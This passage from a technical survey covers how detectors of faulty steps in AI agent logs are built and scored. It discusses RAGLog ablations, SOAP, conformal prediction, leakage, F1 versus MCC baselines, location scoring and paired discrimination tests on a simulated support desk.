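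In its last step, RAGLog applies a fixed rule that removes any flag on the retriever if the evidence flow check finds the needed information only in passages that the reranker dropped.

### Which parts of RAGLog matter

Naveed and colleagues ran ablation tests, in which they removed or changed one part at a time, retrained the classifiers and scored them again.

| Version | F1, natural | F1, injected |
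|---|---|---|
| Complete RAGLog | 0.728 | 0.837 |
| No language-model checks | 0.453 | 0.667 |
| No embedding checks | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| No rule checks | 0.712 | 0.817 |
| No evidence flow check | 0.701 | 0.812 |
| Logistic regression alone | 0.685 | 0.786 |
| Gradient-boosted trees alone | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| Extremely randomised trees alone | 0.714 | 0.816 |
| Three models with equal weights | 0.722 | 0.840 |
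| Each classifier limited to its own stage | 0.716 | 0.818 |
| No 10% limit on false alarms | 0.728 | 0.837 |

The detector relies mostly on the language-model checks. Among them, the evidence flow check is the only one whose removal significantly lowers F1 on both test sets. The embedding checks add little to F1 on natural runs but 0.11 on injected ones, so testing only on injected faults would overstate their value. The difference may be because so many of the injected faults are questions cut in half or misspelled before the search.

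Equal weights do about as well as the weights of ⅓, ½ and ⅙. Extremely randomised trees alone score 0.014 lower on natural runs, a difference that is not statistically significant. They flag 3.0% of the 5,330 clean stages in the natural test set instead of 4.6%, which means about 160 false alarms instead of 245. A team with few reviewers might prefer this version, but should confirm the advantage on new runs. The 10% limit made no difference because the thresholds with the highest F1 already met it.

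Ablating one check at a time can understate the value of checks that overlap. Three of RAGLog's language-model checks examine the generator, and removing any one of them lowers F1 by at most 0.013. The other two probably make up for the missing one, so this doesn't mean that all three are unnecessary.

An analysis costs about half a cent. On natural runs, Claude Code cost about twice as much and Codex seven times as much. Leaving out the most expensive check, which examines each statement in the answer, lowers the cost by 20% and changes F1 by less than 0.01. The five model calls run at the same time, so an analysis takes under five seconds. Replacing Claude Haiku 5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shortens this to two seconds but lowers F1 on natural runs to 0.67.

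These prices don't include the cost of labelling the 1,000 development runs. The classifiers work less well on a pipeline they weren't trained on. When Naveed and colleagues trained on four pipelines and tested on the fifth, F1 on natural runs fell to 0.67. An agent that books flights would need a new set of checks, because RAGLog's are specific to document search.

### Classifiers that score every step

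Other classifiers learn directly from the text of labelled steps instead of using hand-written checks. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) turns each step into a vector and adjusts it using the neighbouring steps. It learns separate weights for earlier and later steps, because the earlier ones help to show whether the step was reasonable and the later ones show its consequences. The model also builds a vector for each agent from that agent's role and steps, and feeds it back into the step vectors, since a sentence that is normal for a planner may be a mistake for a fact-checker. It outputs a probability of fault for every step and every agent.

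On TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs, ASCon found the labelled step in 63% of cases. StepFinder, an earlier trained classifier, found it in 53%, and a language model prompted with the whole log found it in 21%. Trained classifiers of this kind also take little compute to run because they generate no text.

The risk is that trained detectors learn patterns specific to their training collection. Much of TracerTraj's labelling comes from automatic replays and planted faults. On Who&When, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that StepFinder was right in only 16% of the short runs and 13% of the long ones. They had replaced the part that turns text into vectors and used different training data, so the result is not exactly comparable with the 53%, but it suggests that a high score on familiar data may not carry over to other data. When Jiang and colleagues gave ASCon's results to LLM judges,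 the judges' step accuracy on unfamiliar data rose by at least 12.5 points.

### Detectors without step labels

Learning that a run failed is usually much easier than finding the step that caused the failure. SOAP, published in October 2026, uses failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. It reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. These activations must be accessible, but the model can be different from the one that runs the agent, so SOAP also works for agents built on closed models.

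The model reads the task and the log up to a given step, and the activations for that step's text are averaged into one vector, v. SOAP collects these vectors from all steps of the unlabelled failed runs and finds the directions in which they vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so these directions mainly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP keeps a band C of them and measures how strongly the new step lines up with it:

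q(v) = average over directions c in C of (v · c)²

S = 1 / q(v)

A step that has little in common with ordinary behaviour has a small q and therefore a high error score S.

The most unusual step is often a consequence of the error and not the error itself. In the flight booking, the receipt for July might look stranger than the moment when the agent copied the wrong column. SOAP corrects for this with the model's attention weights, which show how much the model drew on each earlier step while reading a later one. For step i, let B_i be the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they draw on step i. The final score is

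S_i + γB_i,

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that copying the wrong column scores 2.0, the receipt scores 2.5, and the steps that draw on the copied list average 2.2. With γ = 0.6, the wrong copy rises to 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.2, or 3.3. The receipt is the last step, so nothing is added and it stays at 2.5.

This correction raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short Who&When runs, but by only about one point, to 34%, on the long runs. SOAP takes less than a second per analysis on one large graphics processor, compared with about six seconds for ErrorProbe using the same model. SOAP can also return a ranked list of steps, and the top five included the labelled step in 51% of the long runs.

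SOAP still needs some step labels, so the description "without step labels" needs a qualification. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used the labels from a fifth of the runs, about 25 short and 12 long ones, to choose the model layer, the band of directions and several other settings. A simple classifier trained on the same labels was right in 44% of the short runs but only 21% of the long ones, so SOAP makes better use of a few labels.

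It is also unclear how much the method learns from the failed runs. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones and chose the settings again, accuracy was still 33% on the short runs and 25% on the long ones. How strongly a vector lines up with random directions mostly reflects its overall size, and using that size alone, without the attention step, found 26% of the errors in the long runs. Some of SOAP's success on those runs may therefore come from a simple property of the text that happens to accompany errors in Who&When.

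Token probabilities did much worse. The step whose wording was least predictable to the model was the faulty one in 4% of the short runs, which is below chance, and 8% of the long ones. This method can miss a wrong decision written in ordinary language and pick an error message instead, because error messages full of codes are hard to predict.

### Sets of steps with a stated chance of containing the error

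Every locator so far can be wrong without giving any sign of it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Feng and colleagues adapted it to return a continuous block of steps. Their method needs a language model or classifier to give each step a suspicion score, and labelled failed runs for calibration. This is the version that removes steps from the end of a run:

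1. In each calibration run, add up the suspicion scores from the first step through the labelled error, and divide by the length of the run.
2. Sort the n results. With a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. In a new failed run, keep adding steps from the start as long as the running total, divided by the length of the run, does not exceed the threshold.

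With 99 calibration runs and a miss rate of 20%, k is 80. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, and the seven steps of the flight booking have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The first five scores add up to 1.5, and 1.5/7 is 0.21. The first six add up to 2.0, and 2.0/7 is 0.29, which is above the threshold. The method therefore returns steps 1 to 5, which include the misreading at step 2.

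The guarantee follows from how the results of step 1 rank. If the new run is of the same kind as the 99 others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the results are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the block includes the labelled error. The guarantee holds even if the suspicion scores are poor, but poor scores make the blocks longer.

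The blocks can be very long. On Who&When, with a target of 80%, the best version removed 31% of the steps on average, so a developer would still have to read more than two-thirds of the run. A block that always starts at step 1 shows only where to stop reading. Another version by Feng and colleagues trims both ends, but it removed at most 22% of the steps because the labelled errors tend to come early.

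The 80% is an average over runs, so the blocks could include the error in nearly all short runs and in far fewer long ones. The guarantee also holds only if the run has failed, has one decisive error, and resembles the calibration runs. A new model or tool can break the last condition. Because calibration uses annotators' labels, the guarantee applies to the step an annotator would have marked, even if the annotator would have been wrong.

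### Information that a deployed detector will not have

A detector's score can be too high because its input during testing included something that will be missing in production. Developers call this leakage. The most obvious example is the correct answer to the task. If the log contains "Paris" and the correct answer is "Lyon", the model can look for the first mention of Paris. When GPT-4o checked the short Who&When runs step by step, it found 25.5% of the errors with the correct answer and 15.3% without it.

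The benefit of providing the answer varies. On the short runs, all-at-once scored 12.5% with the answer and 13.5% without it. On CORRECT-ERROR, a larger collection of failed question-answering runs, providing the answer raised step-by-step accuracy from 31% to 52% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, while SOAP's score with the same model fell by about one point.

Leakage can also exaggerate one method's lead over another. On the short Who&When runs, ErrorProbe with GPT-5 led SOAP by less than 2 points without the answer and by 10 points with it. Supplying the answer is reasonable when developers debug an agent on test questions, but the resulting score does not predict how well the method will work on live requests.

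A successful run of the same task reveals nearly as much. Mulian and colleagues compared a judge that read only the failed run with one that also read a successful run by a different model. They inspected the explanations themselves and found the second judge's better in 12 of 26 cases and equally good in the other 14. Test suites contain such pairs, but when an agent fails on a new customer's request, there is no successful run to compare it with.

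All the detectors tested on Who&When start with the information that a run failed, and SOAP always marks the step with the highest score. If an operator applied SOAP to 1,000 live runs of which 50 had failed, it would also mark a step in each of the 950 successful runs. The operator would first need another detector to decide which runs to examine.

Labellers can safely use the correct answer, as Naveed and colleagues' judges did, as long as the detector never receives it.

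Questions shared between training and test data are easier to overlook. In RAGLog Faults, all five pipelines answer each question, and several retrievers may fail on a question that is hard to match with the right passage. A random split would put some of those runs in the training set and others in the test set, so a classifier could do well by recognising the question. Naveed and colleagues prevented this by using different questions for development and testing, and by keeping each question's runs together when they chose the thresholds.

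Reusing a published detector requires the same care. Naveed and colleagues trained the downloadable version of RAGLog on all the labelled runs, including the test runs. This should make it a better tool, but anyone who scores it on RAGLog Faults will be testing it on its own training data, so a fair test needs new questions.

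## Computing F1 and checking what it rewards

Du and colleagues report an F1 of 0.919 for detecting faulty decisions by agents that build machine-learning models, well above the 0.73 RAGLog reaches on natural faults. However, 60% of the decisions in their test were faulty, compared with 11% of the stages in RAGLog's, and a high fault rate raises F1 even for a detector that cannot distinguish faulty decisions from clean ones. Du and colleagues published the counts behind their score, so anyone can check how much of it reflects detection rather than the fault rate.

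### The experiment behind the 0.919

The detector, the Evaluation Agent, was published in February 2026 and reads the logs of completed runs by the open-source agent AIDE. It scores each decision from 0 to 100 on five criteria: appropriateness for the data and task, consistency with earlier decisions, completeness, efficiency, and risk of problems such as leakage. It flags decisions that score below 60.

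The test covers five standard datasets, with 25 decisions for each. Du and colleagues planted faults in 15 of every 25 because the agents' own errors are "sparse and unlabeled". In one type of fault, the agent shuffles a time series at random before splitting it, so the model can learn from data that comes after the period it has to predict. In another, the agent uses the value to be predicted to build one of the model's inputs. The published precision and recall for each dataset are enough to recover the counts:

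| Dataset | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 12 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.857 |
| Adult Income | 13 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0.929 |
| Titanic | 14 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.933 |
| Diabetes | 14 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.903 |
| California Housing | 15 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.968 |
| All | 68 | 5 | 7 | 45 | 0.919 |

The detector made 4, 2, 2, 3 and 1 mistakes on the five datasets, and chance alone could easily produce that spread. One more missed fault on German Credit would lower the detector's F1 there from 0.857 to 0.815. Du and colleagues instead attribute the differences between datasets to the types of error and the amount of context in the logs.

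From the totals, precision is 68/73, or 0.932, and recall is 68/75, or 0.907. Accuracy is 113/125, or 0.904, and the false-alarm rate is 5/50, or 10%. F1 is 136/(136 + 5 + 7), or 0.919, so the arithmetic is correct.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Chicco and Jurman recommend over F1, uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 when flags have no relation to faults, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. For the Evaluation Agent, it is (3,060 − 35)/√(73 × 75 × 50 × 52), or 0.80. MCC also depends on the fault rate. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would be 0.63 if only 10% of decisions were faulty.

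### The score for flagging everything

Suppose a detector flags every decision. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the fault rate, π. Its F1 is therefore

2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π).

At a fault rate of 60%, a program that marks every decision as faulty without reading the log would get an F1 of 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, on the Evaluation Agent's test.

Flagging everything is also the best an uninformed detector can do at any fault rate above zero, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. If a detector flags a random share q of the decisions, its F1 is about 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q. A detector that flagged 73 of the 125 decisions at random, as many as the Evaluation Agent flagged, would average 0.59.

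The table compares this baseline with published scores. The MCC figures for RAGLog are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Test | Faulty items | F1 of flagging everything | Detector's F1 | Detector's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Agent, decisions | 75 of 125 (60%) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| RAGLog, natural stages | 670 of 6,000 (11%) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| RAGLog, natural runs | 551 of 1,500 (37%) | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
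| RAGLog, injected stages | 419 of 1,978 (21%) | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| RAGLog, injected runs | 333 of 480 (69%) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The Evaluation Agent's score is 68% of the way from the baseline to a perfect 1. RAGLog's 0.73 on natural stages is 66% of the way, so the two results are about equally good by this measure.

This measure is crude, though, because when most runs are faulty, even a useful detector may score only slightly higher on F1 than flagging everything. In RAGLog's injected set, where 69% of the runs are faulty, Claude Code's F1 was 0.89, only 0.07 above the baseline. But it found 81% of the faulty runs and raised false alarms on just 1.4% of the clean ones, and its MCC was about 0.74.

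In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The agents had failed in 596 of 660 runs, and the judge called 99% of all runs failures. Its F1 must therefore be between 0.94 and 0.95, regardless of which runs it judged successful, and flagging every run would score 0.95.

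Naagarajan and Streif instead report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge's AUROC was 0.433, no better than guessing. A detector that used the agent's internal activations reached 0.787 on the same runs.

### What the experiment leaves open

The Evaluation Agent's result is clearly better than flagging everything. How far it applies to other decisions depends on several details of the experiment.

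With five false alarms among only 50 clean decisions, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22% (exact 95% interval). This uncertainty matters most when faults are rare, because most flags can then be false alarms.

Du and colleagues write in their description of the experiment that an LLM judge generated the scores, but elsewhere they write that the scoring used rule-based heuristics and that the implementation added "calibrated noise" instead of calling a language model. The timing supports the second account. The component that assesses decisions took 0.12 milliseconds, while they estimate that language models would need 35 to 140 seconds for 70 evaluations. The 0.919 is therefore evidence about rules with simulated noise, not about an LLM judge. Du and colleagues don't explain how they chose the amount of noise, which affects how many decisions end up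 on the wrong side of 60.

Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds. The mean F1 was 0.895, and the middle 95% of the results ranged from 0.851 to 0.937. Only 14.4% of the seeds matched or exceeded the published value of 0.919, which the researchers call "favorable but reproducible", so the mean is the better figure to quote.

The paper describes the thresholds as predefined but doesn't mention using a separate set of decisions to choose them. A round number like 60 doesn't look finely tuned. It is also unclear which score has to fall below 60, since one passage refers to the risk score and another to a composite of the rubric.

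According to Du and colleagues, the seven missed faults were borderline cases whose descriptions "lacked explicit anti-patterns", meaning recognisable bad practices. This suggests that whether the rules catch a fault depends on how its description is worded. An agent may leak test data in an ordinary line of code without describing the leak in words that match a rule. Planted faults with clear descriptions could therefore be easier to catch than natural ones.

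The paper lists the faults by type, such as data leakage and unsuitable models, and reports that the detector caught leakage consistently in all five datasets. If the same 15 faults appear in every dataset, the test contains only 15 different faults, not 75. Finding 14 of 15 would be compatible with a true recall anywhere from 68% to nearly 100%.

This experiment included no other detector. A keyword search for common mistakes would have been a good baseline, since it would show whether the five-part rubric adds anything.

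Du and colleagues did include baselines in a second experiment, on 60 short samples of agents' reasoning. Twelve samples were valid and 48 contained one of four kinds of error. The Evaluation Agent was right on 75%, a keyword-based detector on 28% and an LLM judge on 27%. It isn't clear whether a correct answer had to name the kind of error. If "valid" or "invalid" was enough, calling every sample invalid would score 80%, higher than all three. If it had to name the kind, giving the same answer every time would score 20%. The second reading is more plausible because the baselines' scores would be strangely low under the first.

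Du and colleagues call their experiments, which cover only tabular data and one agent system, proofs of concept. They expect more variation with real language-model calls, and they describe the scores as signals for an audit rather than verdicts on what is true. Their result supports the conclusion that rules can pick out many textbook mistakes in a log, but it gives little indication of how often the same rules would find an agent's own mistakes.

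### One set of predictions, several F1 scores

The same predictions can produce quite different F1 scores, depending on how researchers add them up. Naveed and colleagues publish three scores for RAGLog on the natural runs:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Add up the counts for all stages, then compute F1 (pooled or micro F1) | 0.73 |
| Compute F1 for each type of stage, then average (macro F1) | 0.56 |
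| Count each run once, as faulty or clean | 0.81 |

The macro score is low mostly because of the embedder. RAGLog found none of the 10 natural embedder faults, so its F1 for that stage is 0. The other four stages average 0.70, so the mean over all five is 0.56. With GPT-5 Mini in place of Claude Haiku 5.5, RAGLog found one embedder fault and raised three false alarms. That detection raised the stage's F1 from 0 to 0.14 and macro F1 by nearly 0.03, but barely affected pooled F1.

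Macro F1 can also change which dataset looks easiest. RAGLog's pooled F1 is 0.77 on DragonBall, which has generated documents, and 0.69 on MS MARCO, which has real search queries. Its macro F1 is 0.62 on DragonBall and 0.63 on MS MARCO. Naveed and colleagues leave the embedder stage out of MS MARCO's average because that dataset has no embedder faults, while DragonBall's average includes a zero.

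Macro F1 is reasonable if each stage matters equally, for example because a different team maintains each one. Pooled F1 suits someone who wants to find as many faults as possible without too many false alarms. Naveed and colleagues use pooled F1 as their main score, partly because a few predictions about a rare fault can greatly change the macro average.

F1 is higher for whole runs than for stages because a flag on the wrong stage can still count as correct. If the retriever is faulty but RAGLog flags the generator, counting stages gives one false positive and one false negative, while counting runs gives one true positive. Faults are also more common among runs than among stages, which raises F1 further. MCC is about 0.69 for both runs and stages, so the increase in F1 from 0.73 to 0.81 is not good evidence that RAGLog is better at detecting faulty runs than faulty stages.

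### Which class is positive

F1 ignores true negatives, so it depends on which class is treated as positive. If "clean" is the positive class, the Evaluation Agent has 45 true positives, 7 false positives and 5 false negatives, and its F1 is 90/102, or 0.88. The effect is much larger for RAGLog on natural stages, where F1 rises from 0.73 to about 0.96 because nearly nine-tenths of the stages are clean and easy to classify correctly. MCC is the same whichever class is positive.

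Papers on agents differ in which class they treat as positive. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) use successful runs. Their precision is the share of "success" verdicts that are correct, so low precision means that many of the runs the judge passes had failed. In fault detection, where failure is the positive class, the same mistakes would lower recall.

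Their results also include evidence for F1. They tested how well 30 combinations of judging method and language model ranked smartphone agents by success rate. Judges with a higher F1 ranked the agents more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.90), while precision had no correlation with ranking quality (0.00). About 53% of the runs in this benchmark succeeded, so the result may not hold where one class is rare.

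*MPBench* (2025), a test of error detection in reasoning about text and images, avoids choosing between the classes by averaging the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect ones. On this measure, the Evaluation Agent would score (0.92 + 0.88)/2, or 0.90.

### Other scores called F1

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, use the name F1 for a different formula. Their benchmark has 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A detector must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If A_e is its accuracy on solutions with an error and A_c its accuracy on correct solutions, the score is

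2 A_e A_c / (A_e + A_c).

This F1 is the harmonic mean of A_e and A_c, not of precision and recall. A_e is like recall, except that the detector must also find the right step, and A_c is specificity. Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to balance being too critical against missing errors. A detector that reports an error in every solution scores 0 because its A_c is 0. The score doesn't depend on the proportion of solutions that contain errors.

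The difference can be large when faults are rare. RAGLog finds 78% of the faulty natural stages and passes 95.4% of the clean ones. The harmonic mean of these two figures is 0.86, while the ordinary F1 is 0.73. For the Evaluation Agent, the harmonic mean is slightly lower than F1, at 0.90 compared with 0.92.

Researchers still use this version. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) calls it F1 and gives the definition. The shared name causes confusion. For example, *MPBench* describes the ProcessBench score as the F1 of the negative class, which would be a mean of precision and recall. Readers should therefore check the formula for any F1 in a paper on reasoning errors before comparing it with another F1.

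### Choosing a threshold to maximise F1

Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled data. Lipton and colleagues show that, if the detector's probabilities are accurate, this threshold is half the best F1 the detector can reach.

F1 equals 2TP divided by the total number of flags and faults. Flagging one more decision with fault probability s adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if s is greater than half the current F1.

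To maximise F1, a detector whose best F1 is 0.8 should therefore flag decisions with a fault probability above 0.4. One whose best F1 is 0.4 should flag everything above 0.2, although four out of five decisions near that threshold are clean. Maximising F1 thus means tolerating more false alarms from a worse detector. An operator's threshold should depend instead on how many clean decisions are worth reviewing to find one fault. If that number is nine, the threshold should be 0.1, however good the detector is.

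The verdict on a decision can also depend on what else is in the test set. In an example by Lipton and colleagues, a decision with a 0.1 probability of being faulty is flagged if it is the most suspicious in its group. In a large group where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is 1/3 and the decision passes.

When faults are rare, maximising F1 can lead to absurd thresholds. If a detector had no information about embedders, the best F1 for that stage would come from flagging all 1,500 of them. The score would be 20/1,510, or 0.013, which is still better than 0, so someone who maximised macro F1 would accept the 1,490 false alarms. Naveed and colleagues' 10% limit on false alarms rules this out.

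Choosing the threshold on the test data inflates F1, because the chosen threshold may fit chance patterns in that data. It also guarantees at least the F1 of flagging every decision, since a low enough threshold flags them all. For the Evaluation Agent's 125 decisions, that minimum is 0.75, even if the probabilities are random.

### Scoring the location of a fault

Researchers who test whether a detector finds the right step usually report accuracy instead of F1, because each failed run has one labelled step and the detector predicts one. The strictest version counts only exact matches, while others also accept nearby steps. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces dependencies between steps, counts a prediction as correct if it is within k steps of the label, for k from 1 to 5.

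A small allowance is useful when detectors and annotators number steps differently, as may have happened in the test by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, but a large allowance can make the task trivial. The short runs in Who&When have at most ten steps. If the steps are numbered from 0 to 9, a program that always answers "step 4" is never more than five steps off, so it gets a perfect score at k = 5.

The same allowance is small relative to a long run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Five steps on either side of an answer make an 11-step window, or 7% of an average run. The window covers about 22% of a typical run in the benchmark's shortest group of tasks and about 4% in the longest. A score that combines these groups is hard to interpret, so it helps to report exact accuracy as well and to separate short runs from long ones.

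Annotators often disagree by more steps than an allowance can cover. When two people labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps within five of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% they were more than 20 steps apart, which suggests they blamed different mistakes. The best of six methods found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs and came within five steps in 37.4%.

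Zhang and colleagues checked whether label disagreements affected the ranking. For each of the 294 runs with several annotations, they picked one person's label at random, then scored all six methods again. They did this 10,000 times, and the same method had the highest exact accuracy every time. The top method's rank is therefore more reliable than its accuracy figure.

Scoring judges on finding the first error is also harsher than scoring them on every step, because they have to be right about every earlier step too. Fan and colleagues compared judges' results on all runs with those on the longest quarter. On the long runs, the share of steps that judges graded correctly was 4 to 13 points lower, while the share of runs in which they found the first error was 11 to 22 points lower.

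Location scores need a baseline, as F1 does. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases. Most failures in their customer-service runs are omissions, in which the agent gives up while it could still finish the task. No single step makes such a failure unavoidable, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gives up, which is near the end. When Naagarajan and Streif reran the task from different points, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

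They propose subtracting this kind of success from a detector's score:

1. Score three rules that ignore the content, by always naming the first, middle or last step.
2. Choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Subtract the rule's accuracy from the detector's. The result is called the positional lift.
4. Compute an interval for the lift, and correct for the number of detectors tested.

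This needs only the labelled step numbers and the length of each run. Some published methods keep a clear advantage after the correction, but none of the methods Naagarajan and Streif tested had any advantage on failures where the agent gave up.

A similar baseline for naming the responsible agent always picks the role most often at fault for that kind of task. On LongRCA, it is right in 40.3% of runs. Zhang and colleagues' method reaches 51.1%, while the other five methods score between 19% and 27.5%. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which uses role frequencies from the test labels, but it still shows that 27% accuracy is a weak result here.

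Scoring also needs a rule for missing answers. LongRCA counts invalid answers as wrong when computing accuracy, but excludes them when computing the average distance between the answer and the label. A method could therefore improve its average distance by giving no answer on difficult runs.

### How much a score could change by chance

F1 can be calculated from a simple proportion, the Jaccard index J = TP/(TP + FP + FN), using F1 = 2J/(1 + J), so an interval for J also gives one for F1. Of the Evaluation Agent's 125 decisions, 80 were faulty, flagged or both, and 68 of these were both, so J = 68/80. A 95% interval for J runs from about 0.76 to 0.91, which gives an interval for F1 of about 0.86 to 0.95.

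This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, which they often aren't. In RAGLog's test, if the detector makes an error on a question in one pipeline, it may also make errors on that question in the other four. If the correlation between its errors on two runs of the same question is 0.3, the variance of the score is roughly 2.2 times (1 + 4 × 0.3) as large as with independent runs, and the interval is about 1.5 times as wide.

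Naveed and colleagues deal with this by using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test data. They draw questions at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and they include all of a question's runs each time it is drawn. They compute F1 on the sample, repeat the process 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

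To compare two detectors, they compute both scores on each sample and take the difference. On natural runs, RAGLog leads Claude Code by 0.15 (interval 0.10 to 0.19) and Codex by 0.21 (interval 0.16 to 0.25). A sample with many hard questions lowers both scores, so using the same samples for both detectors largely cancels this effect in the difference. Wang and colleagues similarly keep all attempts at the same smartphone task together.

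Which groups to resample as a unit depends on what the developer wants to know. Resampling questions shows how much the score might change with other questions, but not with other pipelines, since every sample contains the same five pipelines. For the Evaluation Agent, resampling whole datasets would be better than resampling decisions if the same faults recur, but five datasets are too few for a reliable interval.

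A bootstrap on saved answers also doesn't measure the detector's randomness. Zhang and colleagues applied their method three times to the same 30 LongRCA runs, and its exact accuracy was 27%, 30% and 43%. Any two attempts named the same step in only 50% to 57% of the runs. Researchers evaluating detectors built on language models should therefore repeat the whole analysis several times and report the spread as well as the best score.

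## Checking that the detector responds to the fault

Recall counts any flag on a faulty run as a true positive, even if the detector flagged the run for a reason unrelated to the fault. For example, a detector might flag a faulty refund run because the amount is large, and it would have flagged the same run if the agent had made no mistake. Researchers who plant faults in clean runs can check for this by giving the detector the clean and faulty versions of each run.

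### Comparing each fault with its clean parent

Paired discrimination, written Δ, is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean parents. Among n pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which the detector flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the parent. Then

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n.

Pairs in which the detector gives both runs the same verdict add nothing to Δ. A perfect detector has a Δ of 1, and one that flags faulty runs and their parents equally often has a Δ of 0.

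For example, take 20 correct refund runs and remove the eligibility check from a copy of each. Two detectors might give these results:

| Detector | Flags both | Flags only the faulty copy | Flags only the parent | Flags neither | Recall | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Removing the check made Detector A no more likely to flag a run, even though A has the higher recall. Detector B misses eight faults, but 11 of its 12 correct flags appeared only after the check was removed.

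### The support-desk test

Mohammadi used this measure on the simulated support desk. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. A script generated the clean runs by following the procedure exactly. To plant a fault, the injector makes one edit to a clean run and replays the edited run, so the tool results come from the simulated desk.

Five judges assessed the runs:

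- a checker with eight fixed rules
- a reply-only judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, which read the customer's request and the agent's final reply
- a step judge, the same model with the full log and an instruction to check each step
- a smaller step judge, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1
- a majority vote over three answers from the 14B step judge

Here are the results for the two single 14B judges:

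| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge, recall | Reply-only judge, Δ | Step judge, recall | Step judge, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the order up again instead of reading the policy | no | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | no | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | no | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
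| Stops early and sends a holding message | yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

For the first four types, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run as for its parent. No model could tell the two apart, so the judge's recall of 34% to 76% is just the rate at which it flags correct replies.

That rate varied with the kind of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case. Mohammadi could plant skipped checks and wrong amounts only in refund cases, while the first two types occur in every kind of case. The judge's recall was twice as high for bad refunds as for bad policy lookups only because the faults were in different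 kinds of case.

Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall doesn't fully correct for this. The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones, a difference of 0.28, but its Δ was 0.16. The two groups contain different mixes of requests: refunds with a restocking fee make up 37% of the faulty runs and only 17% of the clean ones. Pairing avoids this problem by comparing each faulty run with another run of the same request.

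Recall can also change even when the task stays the same. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, flags on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23, and Δ was zero both times.

The step judge flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the 100 clean runs, although 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

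### Invented promises and a judge that flags everything

The step judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi tested it with four invented sentences. The judge flagged a promised €10 voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three (a replacement on its way, a cancelled subscription and a courier collection) in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run with the subscription sentence, it found all six steps correct and gave 0.92 confidence that the run was clean. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it.

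The 18% recall therefore depends heavily on how often the voucher sentence appeared. With equal numbers of the four sentences, recall would have been about 27%. A test with only a few wordings of a fault can make recall look much higher or lower than it is.

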